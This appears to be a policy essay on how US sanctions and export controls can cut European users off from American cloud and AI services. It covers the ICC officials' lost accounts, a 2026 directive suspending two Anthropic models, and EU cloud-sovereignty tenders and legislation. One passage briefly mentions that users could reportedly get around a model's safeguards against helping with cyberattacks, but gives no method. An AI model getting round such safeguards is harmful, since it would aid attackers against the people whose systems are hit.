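The US government has two main legal tools for making a company stop serving foreign customers. Sanctions forbid Americans to deal with a particular person, organisation or country, while export controls require a licence to supply a particular technology to foreigners. The government used sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court in 2025 and export controls on two AI models in June 2026, and in both cases people in Europe lost an American service.

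### Sanctions on a customer

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad and then block dealings with the foreigners he holds responsible. "US persons" may not provide money, goods or services to anyone on the list kept by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, anyone inside the United States, and companies formed under American law. A deliberate breach can bring up to 20 years in prison.

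A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary, such as AWS's German company, is not normally a US person, but this gives its customers only limited protection. The American parent is not allowed to approve or assist business it could not do itself, and the subsidiary breaks the law if it causes an American to break it, for example by getting engineers in Seattle to repair a sanctioned customer's account. OFAC can also sanction foreign companies that give a listed person material support. European banks often drop customers under US sanctions without being ordered to, because they cannot risk losing access to dollars.

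Sanctions can also cover cloud services to a whole country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the sanctions on Russia already extend to some "cloud-based services". To do the same to an ally, the president would first have to declare an emergency concerning it. That would be extreme, though Trump declared an emergency over Canada in 2025 as a basis for tariffs.

### Export controls on a product

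The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules.

These controls still apply to American software once it is abroad. If a French company sends a copy of a controlled program to Switzerland, BIS treats this as a re-export and can require a licence. It can also require one for an in-country transfer, such as handing the copy to another company in France. US law therefore still applies to a replica of American source code in Brandenburg, or to American cloud software in a French data centre. The main exception is published software, meaning code that anyone can download. The same presumably holds for open-weight models.

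A company can also export something without sending it abroad. If an Indian engineer in San Francisco opens the source code of a controlled program, the law treats her employer as having exported it to India. This "deemed export" rule applies to most foreigners on work visas, but not to permanent residents of the United States. If Germany sent a scientist to work on an American AGI project, BIS could use the rule to end her access to the model's weights while the German government kept paying for its share of the data centres.

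Until June 2026 most lawyers thought that export controls did not cover the use of a hosted service. Someone who queries a hosted model gets only text back, so she receives no controlled item. BIS advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover the service of supplying computing capacity over a network. In 2016, as Harvard Law Review recounts, it added that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that the existing controls did not cover it.

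### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to authorise sanctions against people involved in the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and of allies such as Israel. The court, which sits in The Hague, had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. Karim Khan, its British chief prosecutor, was the first person sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

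Microsoft acknowledged that Khan, the sanctioned official, had been disconnected, but said it had been in touch with the court throughout and had never stopped serving the court itself. Both can be true because Khan was one of many users. Microsoft's statement does not make clear whether its own staff or the court's administrators closed his account. The difference matters little to the user, since a supplier that cannot lawfully serve an official can press the customer to remove him.

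The distinction between an official and the court he worked for mattered only because Washington had not sanctioned the court itself. In September 2025 Reuters reported that Washington was considering such sanctions, under which Microsoft would have needed a licence to supply the court with anything. Meanwhile, OFAC added judges and deputy prosecutors to its sanctions list. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

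The International Criminal Court responded by deciding to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from the German state-owned company Zendis, Handelsblatt reported in October 2025. Nobody can withdraw the right to use open-source software, so the switch directly addresses the risk of being cut off. But the court is a small organisation, and a national tax authority would find the same move much harder.

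This episode is good evidence that sanctions can cut off service to an individual in Europe, wherever the provider stores his data. It is weaker evidence about what Microsoft would do if Washington sanctioned an allied government, which would be a much bigger customer and have more ways to retaliate.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and under the Project Glasswing programme Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

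Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence for any such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties. 9to5Mac reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The government was reportedly concerned that users could get around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks.

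Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, and customers could fall back on them, though not always smoothly. In The National Law Review, a law firm warned companies to look for tools that call the newest model automatically, since staff may depend on a model without knowing it.

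The White House and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was necessary. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official said it was a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Anthropic thought the problem was minor and that the government had misunderstood it. Nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Foreign customers had no part in the dispute and received no warning of the order.

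The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex to his letter. More than 100 American institutions qualified, according to 9to5Mac, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the permission covered their foreign employees. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

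The withdrawal came with commitments. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, records that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". In its restoration notice, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company went into more detail:

- It had trained a new filter against the reported technique, at the cost of blocking more harmless requests.
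- It would give government evaluators expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would tell the government quickly about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic presents the last three as a mix of existing work and its own proposals, so it is unclear which the government insisted on. None protects foreign customers against another order. The company did call for binding rules, with a transparent process that would give users more certainty about access.

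The government also kept some influence after lifting the controls. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with Washington on when international Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. On 26 June, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI had been asked to limit the release. An ally can therefore go without a model because of a request, in which case there is no order for it to challenge.

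### No exemption for allies

The directive treated British and Russian civil servants alike. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, which is some of the work an ally might offer an AGI project, but Britain lost access with everyone else.

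Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials preferred a worldwide reversal to a special deal for allies. Fable 5 did return worldwide, but Mythos 5 returned to American organisations first. From 26 June, a French engineer at a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 while a French government agency could not.

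The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was among those cut off, and that Brussels had to negotiate with the White House rather than with Anthropic. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2026) that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The order came as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals.

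Leaders of the G7 countries met in France from 15 to 17 June and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the French president hoped for progress within weeks. The talks are evidence that allied governments want assured access. Washington had still made no commitment as of 22 June, according to Chandler (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*.

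Other politicians concluded that Europe needs its own technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Government spending does not yet reflect this view. The head of Civo, a British cloud company, told Chandler that 90% of the UK government's cloud spending goes to the American hyperscalers. Civo competes with them for that money, so the figure deserves some caution.

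### A doubtful legal basis

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick had used an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company without first consulting the public. BIS had often used such notices to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the notice is new in that it controls the mere use of technology rather than its transfer.

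Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows controls on exports for military-intelligence purposes in specified countries, including Russia and China. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review finds the first an odd basis for a rule about all foreigners, particularly as the letter did not specify the military-intelligence use.

The harder legal problem is whether answering a foreigner's question exports the model. The government could argue that it does by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of the technology, access resembles a slow transfer of it. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule exempts the program.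 Rozenshtein considers another theory, that particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak reason to block unrelated requests, such as proofreading a letter.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal authority. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process set by law for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). A legal technology company sued the government on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

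The doubts about the order may well be justified, but they did not keep the models running. Anthropic is willing to sue the government and was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another matter, but it complied with this order within hours and negotiated. It probably got its models back sooner than it would have through a lawsuit, which is a further reason to doubt that a provider's promise to litigate would keep a service running.

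### What happened in the European cloud regions

Before the order, a European customer could use Fable 5 without its prompts leaving Europe. On 11 June, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* listed Stockholm as a region that could process requests on its own. It also listed a routing option that kept requests within Europe for customers in Frankfurt, Paris and six other European locations.

None of this delayed the shutdown. AWS announced in a status notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The machines in Stockholm were still there, presumably with the weights on them, but European customers had no right to either and could not start the model themselves.

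When Fable 5 returned to Amazon Bedrock, the option to keep requests within Europe did not. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a test by a Japanese cloud consultancy, found on 1 July that AWS's system listed the model in Ireland rather than Stockholm, but the consultancy could get answers only through the American route. By 26 July AWS offered its European regions only global routing, which may send a request anywhere in the world, while customers in the United States and Canada could still keep their requests in North America. AWS had not changed this by the autumn, so a ministry that may process data only in Europe still could not use the model through AWS. AWS gives no reason, and a chip shortage is as plausible an explanation as the order.

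Customers of the AWS European Sovereign Cloud escaped the disruption because AWS does not appear to have offered Fable 5 there. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that AWS was planning to add an Amazon model, along with open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. The open-weight models are less capable than Fable 5, but customers could keep running them whatever the developers decided.

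### Is it a kill switch?

The US government gave its public answer to allies in a cable that Marco Rubio sent to American diplomats on 16 July. The cable's central claim was "There is no government 'magic button'", according to *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times. Rubio argued that pausing narrow uses of a powerful new technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, is not a "kill switch". Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, thought the June episode had shown that the United States has a real kill switch and is "more than willing to use it".

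Rubio is right about the testing window. Trump's executive order of 2 June asks companies to voluntarily submit new models for testing, and delaying a model by a month does not disrupt a hospital that has never used it. The government also cannot switch off service directly. It needed a company to carry out its cutoff order, and the legal authority for that order was shaky. The order left Anthropic's older models and the rest of the American cloud running.

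But Rubio's description does not fit the June directive, which the cable did not mention. The directive applied to every use of the two models, including harmless ones, and to products already on the market. Because such a letter can cut off a service worldwide in one evening, it is in practice a kill switch.

Grudler's claim about willingness is harder to support. The government said its controls targeted a flaw in the product, American customers also lost access, and the controls ended within three weeks. This looks more like a clumsy product recall than an attack on Europe. The sanctions on the court's officials are better evidence of willingness, because Washington used them to punish foreigners for decisions it disliked. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that he sympathised with the safety worries behind the June order, but that the administration's habit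 of using tariffs and sanctions against friends made it hard to reassure them.

If AI companies start to verify nationality, the next order could also cut off foreigners alone, and far fewer voters would notice. Anthropic shut out Americans only because it could not tell them from foreigners, and the Americans' complaints gave Washington a strong reason to settle the matter quickly.

Rubio told diplomats to promote American AI infrastructure with the words "They build it. It's yours." This promise would be a good answer to the worry about kill switches if the buyer received the weights and controlled the machines, but a customer of a hosted model owns neither.

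### Testing the three forms

A sanction on one customer or an export ban on one product would affect the three forms of sovereign cloud differently. Only the data boundary has had anything close to a real test, so the other entries in the table are judgements.

| Form | Sanction on one customer | Export ban on one product |
|---|---|---|
| Data boundary | The provider must cut the customer off and can do so from the United States | The product stops, as Fable 5 did in Stockholm |
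| Provider-owned sovereign cloud | The local companies are probably not US persons, but their owner cannot support the customer and can tell them to end the contract | The owner would probably have the product switched off; otherwise installed copies could run without updates |
| Partner-operated cloud | The service probably continues at first, but the operator risks sanctions and its supplier may limit support | Installed copies probably keep running, but updates stop and US law still claims control over them |

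The US government could plausibly sanction the head of a European regulator for fining American technology companies. In December 2025 it took the much milder step of barring Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States.

If her agency used Microsoft's ordinary cloud with the EU Data Boundary, she would be in Khan's position, even if Microsoft contested the order as promised.

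On the AWS cloud, the European companies could in theory keep serving her, but they would have to ensure that no American citizen on their staff worked on her account and that no engineer in Seattle helped fix a fault affecting it. Amazon would probably find it simpler to end the contract.

Bleu, the French operator of Microsoft software, would have a better chance of keeping her online. Its owners, Orange and Capgemini, are not US persons and could decide to continue her service. But OFAC might treat Microsoft's support for Bleu as an indirect service to her, and Capgemini has a large American business to protect. If the French government wanted Bleu to resist US pressure, it would probably have to support the company publicly and perhaps cover its losses.

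The partner-operated cloud has a clearer advantage under an export ban. If Google had installed a closed AI model at S3NS before the ban, Google could not log in to remove it, and French engineers could leave it running. BIS might require a licence to pass the model on to customers and, if S3NS refused, could bar American companies from supplying it with anything else. S3NS would then be risking its whole cloud to keep one model. If Google ran the model on its own servers and S3NS only forwarded questions to it, the ban would end the service at once.

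### The EU Blocking Statute

The EU's Blocking Statute forbids EU companies to comply with the American sanctions laws listed in its annex, though a company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would cause it serious harm. The statute also lets anyone who suffers a loss because of those laws claim damages. The EU adopted it in 1996 in response to American measures on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 after Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran.

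In the leading case, Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, tried in 2018 to end its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company can breach the statute even if no American authority has ordered it to act. If the evidence suggests that the company was following the sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason. But the court told judges to consider whether keeping the contract would expose the company to disproportionate losses. Deutsche Telekom had a lot at stake because it earned about half its revenue in the United States.

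The statute would have helped neither Khan nor the users of Fable 5. Its annex covers American laws on Cuba and Iran. By the end of 2025 the Commission had not added the sanctions on the court, despite calls from the European Parliament, and the annex has never included the general export-control rules. The statute binds companies established in the EU, so it also could not have obliged Anthropic, in San Francisco, to serve users in Madrid. Fines are also low. The maximum in Germany is €500,000, which is small compared with the cost of losing the American market.

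Adding more US laws to the annex of the EU blocking statute would be most useful for a provider-owned cloud. If the annex listed the US measure behind an Amazon instruction to drop a customer, obeying the instruction would break EU law. The managing directors in Germany could then refuse the instruction, which probably binds them today, and keep the customer's service running for as long as the cloud could manage without help from Amazon in Seattle. The Commission can add a law to the annex itself, unless the Parliament or the member states object.

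## The terms allied governments already set as buyers

Tenders are better evidence of what governments want than complaints about American orders, which governments can make without changing what they buy. Officials who write a strict requirement into a tender have to pay for it and may find that no supplier can meet it. Purchases can still mislead. A ministry that renews its Microsoft licences may like the terms, or it may have decided that moving would cost too much. The European Commission was running its offices on Microsoft 365 in 2025, the year it wrote its own test for sovereign clouds.

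### How the Commission scores a cloud

The European Commission wrote its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) for a tender to supply EU institutions and agencies. The framework has eight objectives, which range from who controls the provider to where its hardware comes from. Each bidder receives an assurance level, which determines whether it is eligible, and a score, which helps rank the eligible bidders.

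The assurance levels run from 0 to 4. At level 0, non-EU companies have exclusive control and only foreign law applies. At level 1, EU law applies formally but is hard to enforce. Level 2 requires enforceable EU law but lets non-EU companies keep indirect control. At level 3, their control must be marginal. At level 4, they must have no control, and the service must have no critical foreign dependencies.

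The European Commission assigns a cloud service a level for each of eight objectives. Under its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published in June 2026, the lowest of these levels becomes the level of the whole service, so excellent encryption can't make up for a foreign owner.

The guidance also suggests what each level would mean if Washington ordered a supplier to stop service. At level 2, the Commission accepts some exposure to export controls, and accepts that a service cut off from its foreign supplier would keep running but without updates or security patches. Level 3 requires a complete guarantee of continued operation and no exposure of member states to export controls. It also requires AI designed in the EU, which seems to rule out American models, whoever hosts them. Level 4 adds protection for international institutions, presumably with the International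 Criminal Court in mind. The Commission concedes that level 4 can't be met for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware.

The Commission calculates the score by dividing a bidder's marks on each objective by the maximum available, multiplying by the objective's weight and adding up the eight results. The weights in the table below are official, but the marks are assumptions. They use a simple scale of 0 to 4, whereas the Commission's assessors worked from 43 questions. The table's provider-owned cloud resembles the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, and its partner-operated cloud resembles S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's software.

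| Objective | Weight | Provider-owned: mark (points) | Partner-operated: mark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic: who decides, and whether the service would survive an order to stop | 15 | 1 (3.75) | 3 (11.25) |
| Legal: exposure to foreign law | 10 | 1 (2.5) | 3 (7.5) |
| Data and AI: keys, location, access records and origin of AI models | 10 | 3 (7.5) | 3 (7.5) |
| Operational: whether Europeans can run the service alone | 15 | 2 (7.5) | 3 (11.25) |
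| Supply chain: origin of hardware and software | 20 | 1 (5) | 1 (5) |
| Technology: open standards and open code | 15 | 1 (3.75) | 1 (3.75) |
| Security and compliance | 10 | 3 (7.5) | 3 (7.5) |
| Environmental sustainability | 5 | 3 (3.75) | 3 (3.75) |
| Total | 100 | 41.25 | 57.5 |

In the first row, for example, the provider-owned cloud gets one mark out of four, which earns it 3.75 of the 15 points available. The partner-operated cloud scores 16.25 points more overall, and the whole difference comes from the strategic, legal and operational objectives. Both clouds lose 26.25 of the 35 points for supply chain and technology because both run American software on foreign hardware. A more lenient assessor might give Amazon's structure two marks each for strategy and law, which would raise its total to 47.5, still ten points below the partner-operated cloud.

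Exposure to foreign law has a weight of only 10, half that of the supply chain, which is surprising given how much Europeans argue about the CLOUD Act. The Commission explains that the tender already has significant legal safeguards elsewhere. A provider wholly exposed to American warrants would lose at most ten points from its score, so keeping it out depends mainly on the minimum level.

It is unclear whether a provider-owned cloud would reach level 2. The guidance asks for isolation through separate legal entities, which Amazon has created in Germany. But level 2 allows only indirect foreign control, and an assessor could reasonably decide that a sole owner who can instruct the managers has more than indirect control.

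### The April 2026 tender

On 17 April 2026 the Commission awarded the contracts, worth €180 million over six years according to Reuters' *EU Commission awards 180 million euro cloud contract to four European providers* (2026). Four groups won:

- Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with the French providers OVHcloud and Clever Cloud
- STACKIT, the cloud business of Germany's Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl
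- Scaleway, part of the French telecoms group Iliad
- Proximus, a Belgian telecoms operator, with S3NS, the French AI developer Mistral, and Clarence, a Luxembourg company that runs Google's air-gapped cloud

The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) lists the Proximus group at level 2, the minimum, and the other three at level 3. The Commission concluded that non-European technology can meet the minimum if the operator works within a strict enough framework. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

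The Commission was therefore willing to buy American code, provided that European companies operated it. It also accepted the risk that this code might stop receiving updates. The risk was easier to accept because the Commission had hired three other groups that write their own software. It says it split the award partly to avoid depending on one provider. An ally in an American AGI project would have no alternative suppliers, so it might find the same risk unacceptable.

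The award notice also claims that level 3 providers are immune from supply-chain disruption by non-EU companies. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidance two months later, in which it admitted the dependence on foreign chips. If the US government restricted chip sales, STACKIT could keep its existing machines running but would have trouble adding more.

The tender is a small sample of what European governments buy. It is worth about €30 million a year, or roughly 0.05 percent of the European cloud market in 2024. The Commission also relied heavily on bidders' own declarations, and it admits in its guidance that checking them took a lot of work.

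### The draft Cloud and AI Development Act

The framework applied to one tender, though other buyers may copy it. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would require public bodies across the EU to buy according to a similar scale. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes the Act as the core of a wider package on technological sovereignty. The Act's four "Union assurance levels" have similar names to the framework's levels but do not match them. The criteria for the Act's levels are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

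| Level | Main conditions | Position of an American-owned provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU company with its infrastructure and customer data in the EU; the provider assesses itself | Eligible |
| 2 | Staff and support in the EU; an independent audit; safeguards against interference by a foreign owner or state | Eligible if the safeguards satisfy the auditor |
| 3 | No foreign control of the provider; EU citizens as staff | Ineligible, unless the Commission recognises the owner's country |
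| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or of how its software develops | Ineligible, without exception |

Level 1 requires customer data, including metadata and telemetry (the measurements a service sends back about its use), to stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary includes Norway and Switzerland and allows security logs to be sent to the United States, so it would probably fail Level 1 in its current form. AWS might have to stop sending operational data abroad. Both companies could fix these problems without any change in ownership.

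Level 2 matters most for provider-owned clouds. A foreign-controlled provider must show that it has measures to prevent a foreign state from reaching customer data or disrupting the service. It must also show that its owner cannot use its control to impose foreign sanctions that have no basis in European law. A strict auditor would fail Amazon because it can tell its German managers to end a customer's contract. A more lenient auditor might accept customer-held keys, the rules on European staff and a successful disconnection test as sufficient.

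The European Commission writes in the preamble to the draft Act that the "tailored versions" providers have launched do not address the core sovereignty issues. It nevertheless left level 2 open to foreign-owned companies, perhaps because closing it would exclude the suppliers most ministries already use.

From level 2, the Act also requires providers that use foreign software to block any remote feature that could disrupt the service and to submit the software's security-relevant parts to a source-code audit. They need a written plan for replacing the software if the vendor fails or a foreign state imposes restrictions, such as the June 2026 export-control directive.

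A partner-operated cloud such as S3NS could qualify for level 3, because that level permits foreign software under the same safeguards. S3NS would have to change how it gets support, which must come from EU residents and from companies free of foreign control. It could not simply ask Google's engineers to diagnose a fault. Level 4 would exclude S3NS, Bleu and Delos, because Google or Microsoft decides how each one's software develops. The criteria don't cover hardware, so the Act avoids the chip problem that made the framework's highest level unattainable.

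#### Which work needs which level

Level 1 would be the default for public bodies. Those whose work helps preserve public order would need level 2, 3 or 4. This group includes defence, policing, border control and the courts, as well as public activities in sectors such as energy and health. Each member state would use a risk assessment to match activities to levels, within a year of the Act entering into force and every two years after that.

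The Commission expects most public services won't need the highest levels. It would set the assessment method, including how states use the highest level for their most critical activities, such as defence, and it could overrule a state that chose the wrong level. A museum might plausibly be assigned level 1, a hospital level 2 and military planning level 4, but governments will argue about many of the cases in between.

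An authority that had to change provider would get 12 months at most. That is optimistic, given how slow public-sector migrations are.

The Act lets buyers ignore the levels when no comparable recognised service exists, when a similar tender in the past year produced no suitable bids, or when compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The first exception could apply very widely to AI. A ministry that wanted the best American model could argue that no European service compares with it, and the levels would then not apply where Europe was most dependent. An AGI project far ahead of all others would fit this exception.

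Customers would gain a right to claim compensation for losses if a provider breached its obligations. This would help customers whose contracts cap damages, but they would have to prove that the provider broke the Act, not just that it failed to stop the US government.

#### The opening for partner countries

American ownership need not disqualify a provider from level 3 for ever. Under Article 18 of the draft, the Commission could recognise a foreign country if that country meets all of these conditions:

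- The EU has found that its privacy law protects personal data adequately.
- It has no power over providers that conflicts with EU limits on foreign access to non-personal data.
- It has no measures to make a provider disrupt a service, or apply sanctions that are not legitimate under European law.
- It has no measures to impede the supply of the provider's state-of-the-art technology.
- It keeps its market open to EU cloud services.
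- It gives European-controlled cloud services equivalent access to its public contracts.

These conditions apply to the foreign state, whereas AWS and Microsoft can only make promises about their own conduct. They also depend on what powers the state has, so a government could not meet them by promising not to use those powers. The United States would fail the third and fourth conditions because its sanctions and export-control laws give it the powers they rule out, and it used those powers in 2025 and 2026. Section 702 probably conflicts with the second condition. Even the first is doubtful, because the EU's finding on American privacy law covers only companies that join the Data Privacy Framework.

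Read literally, the conditions would also exclude some of America's other allies, such as Britain and Japan, because they have sanctions laws and export controls. The Commission discussed its plans with both countries and Switzerland while drafting the Act, so it presumably means to apply the conditions flexibly. The decision would then depend partly on how much the Commission trusts a government not to use its powers against Europe.

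The Commission would have to amend, suspend or repeal a recognition if the country stopped meeting the conditions. Eurosmart, an association of digital-security companies, asks for regular reviews as well in its *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). That seems sensible, since a foreign law can change long before anyone uses it.

None of this is law yet. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) still described the Act as a proposal in August. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it can take effect. If that took two years, the first risk assessments might not be due until 2029, and some authorities would have until 2030 to move. The criteria for level 2 could change a lot in the meantime, and American companies have a strong incentive to lobby on them.

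### Two refusals over digital identity

Kyndryl, an American IT services company that used to be part of IBM, announced in November 2025 that it would buy Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider. Solvinity hosts the platform behind DigiD, the log-in that people in the Netherlands use to file taxes and deal with pension funds and health insurers. The Dutch government blocked the purchase.

This case isolates ownership unusually well. The sale need not have moved any servers or replaced any staff, and Solvinity could have kept running the same software. The obvious change was that Solvinity would have had an American parent that could give it instructions and could itself receive orders from Washington. The Dutch government apparently would not accept that for a system whose failure would lock millions of people out of public services. Blocking a sale is much easier than replacing a supplier that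 is already American-owned, so the decision doesn't show that the Dutch would remove Microsoft from their ministries.

The Swiss government retreated from using AWS for the E-ID, its national electronic identity. Only 50.4% of voters had approved the E-ID in September 2025, so the government needed to keep the public's trust. But voters had rejected an earlier version in 2021, largely because private companies would have issued it, so some of the resistance to AWS may have been resistance to any private company. The federal administration had also chosen AWS, Microsoft and other foreign companies for a general cloud contract in 2021, and it did not ban them when it retreated over the E-ID.

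Identity systems are a special case in both countries because they hold data on almost everyone and many other services stop when they fail. A government can reasonably refuse American control of these systems while accepting it for less critical ones, such as a meeting-room calendar.

### Secret work on American clouds

Some allies use American providers for highly classified work. In July 2024 the Australian government chose AWS to build a top-secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years. AWS is to build three dedicated data centres in Australia, and a local subsidiary will run them with security-cleared staff. The Australian agencies wanted the cloud to work with those of their American and British counterparts.

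Other buyers have asked for different arrangements:

- **Britain:** The intelligence agencies GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 reportedly signed a contract with AWS in 2021 on condition that the data stayed in Britain and Amazon could not read it. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence bought a separate sovereign cloud from Google for £400 million.
- **Germany:** BWI, the state-owned IT company of the armed forces, agreed in 2025 to install Google's air-gapped cloud in its own data centres. It planned two physically separate systems by the end of 2027.
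- **NATO:** The alliance's communications agency chose Google's air-gapped cloud in November 2025 for a centre in Poland that analyses the war in Ukraine and trains allied forces.

All these buyers wanted control over where their data is stored and who can access it. None required domestically written software, and Australia did not even require a local owner. The German arrangement is the safest against a remote shutdown, because BWI owns the buildings and can keep the machines running. In Australia, an AWS subsidiary will have physical control of the equipment, so the government depends more on the loyalty of cleared staff and on its own power to intervene.

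Australia and Britain trust American companies with military secrets, while the Dutch government refuses to let one own DigiD, its log-in service. One reason for the difference is that the military clouds are isolated, which removes most of the routes by which data could leave, whereas DigiD has to stay connected to the public internet. Australia and Britain also already share much of their intelligence with the United States, so disclosure to Washington worries them less than disclosure to Beijing. They depend on American weapons too, so a cloud adds to an existing dependence. The Dutch government gains no military cooperation by exposing DigiD to an American owner.

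These contracts are the closest precedent for how allies might behave towards an AGI project, because the buyers had a lot at stake and accepted American technology anyway. The public announcements contain no promise that updates would continue if the US government objected to an ally's policy. The buyers may have negotiated such a promise in secret, or they may have thought they couldn't get one. Either way, it would be rash to assume that every ally would make continued updates a minimum term.

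### Exclusion by nationality

American officials and business groups object that Europe is excluding companies because of where they come from. Marco Rubio made this complaint in his cable defending the CLOUD Act, and the US Chamber of Commerce argues that ownership rules discriminate against American firms without making anyone safer. *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions* (Szczepanski, 2026) found that American cloud companies were criticising the new European Act on the day the Commission presented it.

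The objection is partly right. At levels 3 and 4, an American-owned company is ineligible however good its security is, and an Australian engineer living in Berlin could not work on the service. The conditions for partner countries include an open market and equal access to public contracts, which have nothing to do with whether a service might stop. Under the draft, buyers of innovative cloud and AI services must also give extra marks for contributions to European industry, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120. These are trade and industrial policies, and it would be more honest to defend them as such.

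The Commission replies that it is protecting public order, which the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement allows as a ground for restrictions. It adds that the strictest levels would apply only where a risk assessment finds them necessary, and that companies from recognised countries could compete at level 3. The Commission also has a sound reason to consider ownership, because an American owner can pass an American order on to its subsidiary.

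The United States applies similar rules at home. The Pentagon requires foreign-owned companies that do classified work to limit their owners' influence, often by appointing government-approved American citizens to the board. BAE Systems, a British company, runs much of its American defence business this way. It owns the business and keeps the profits but cannot freely direct the work.

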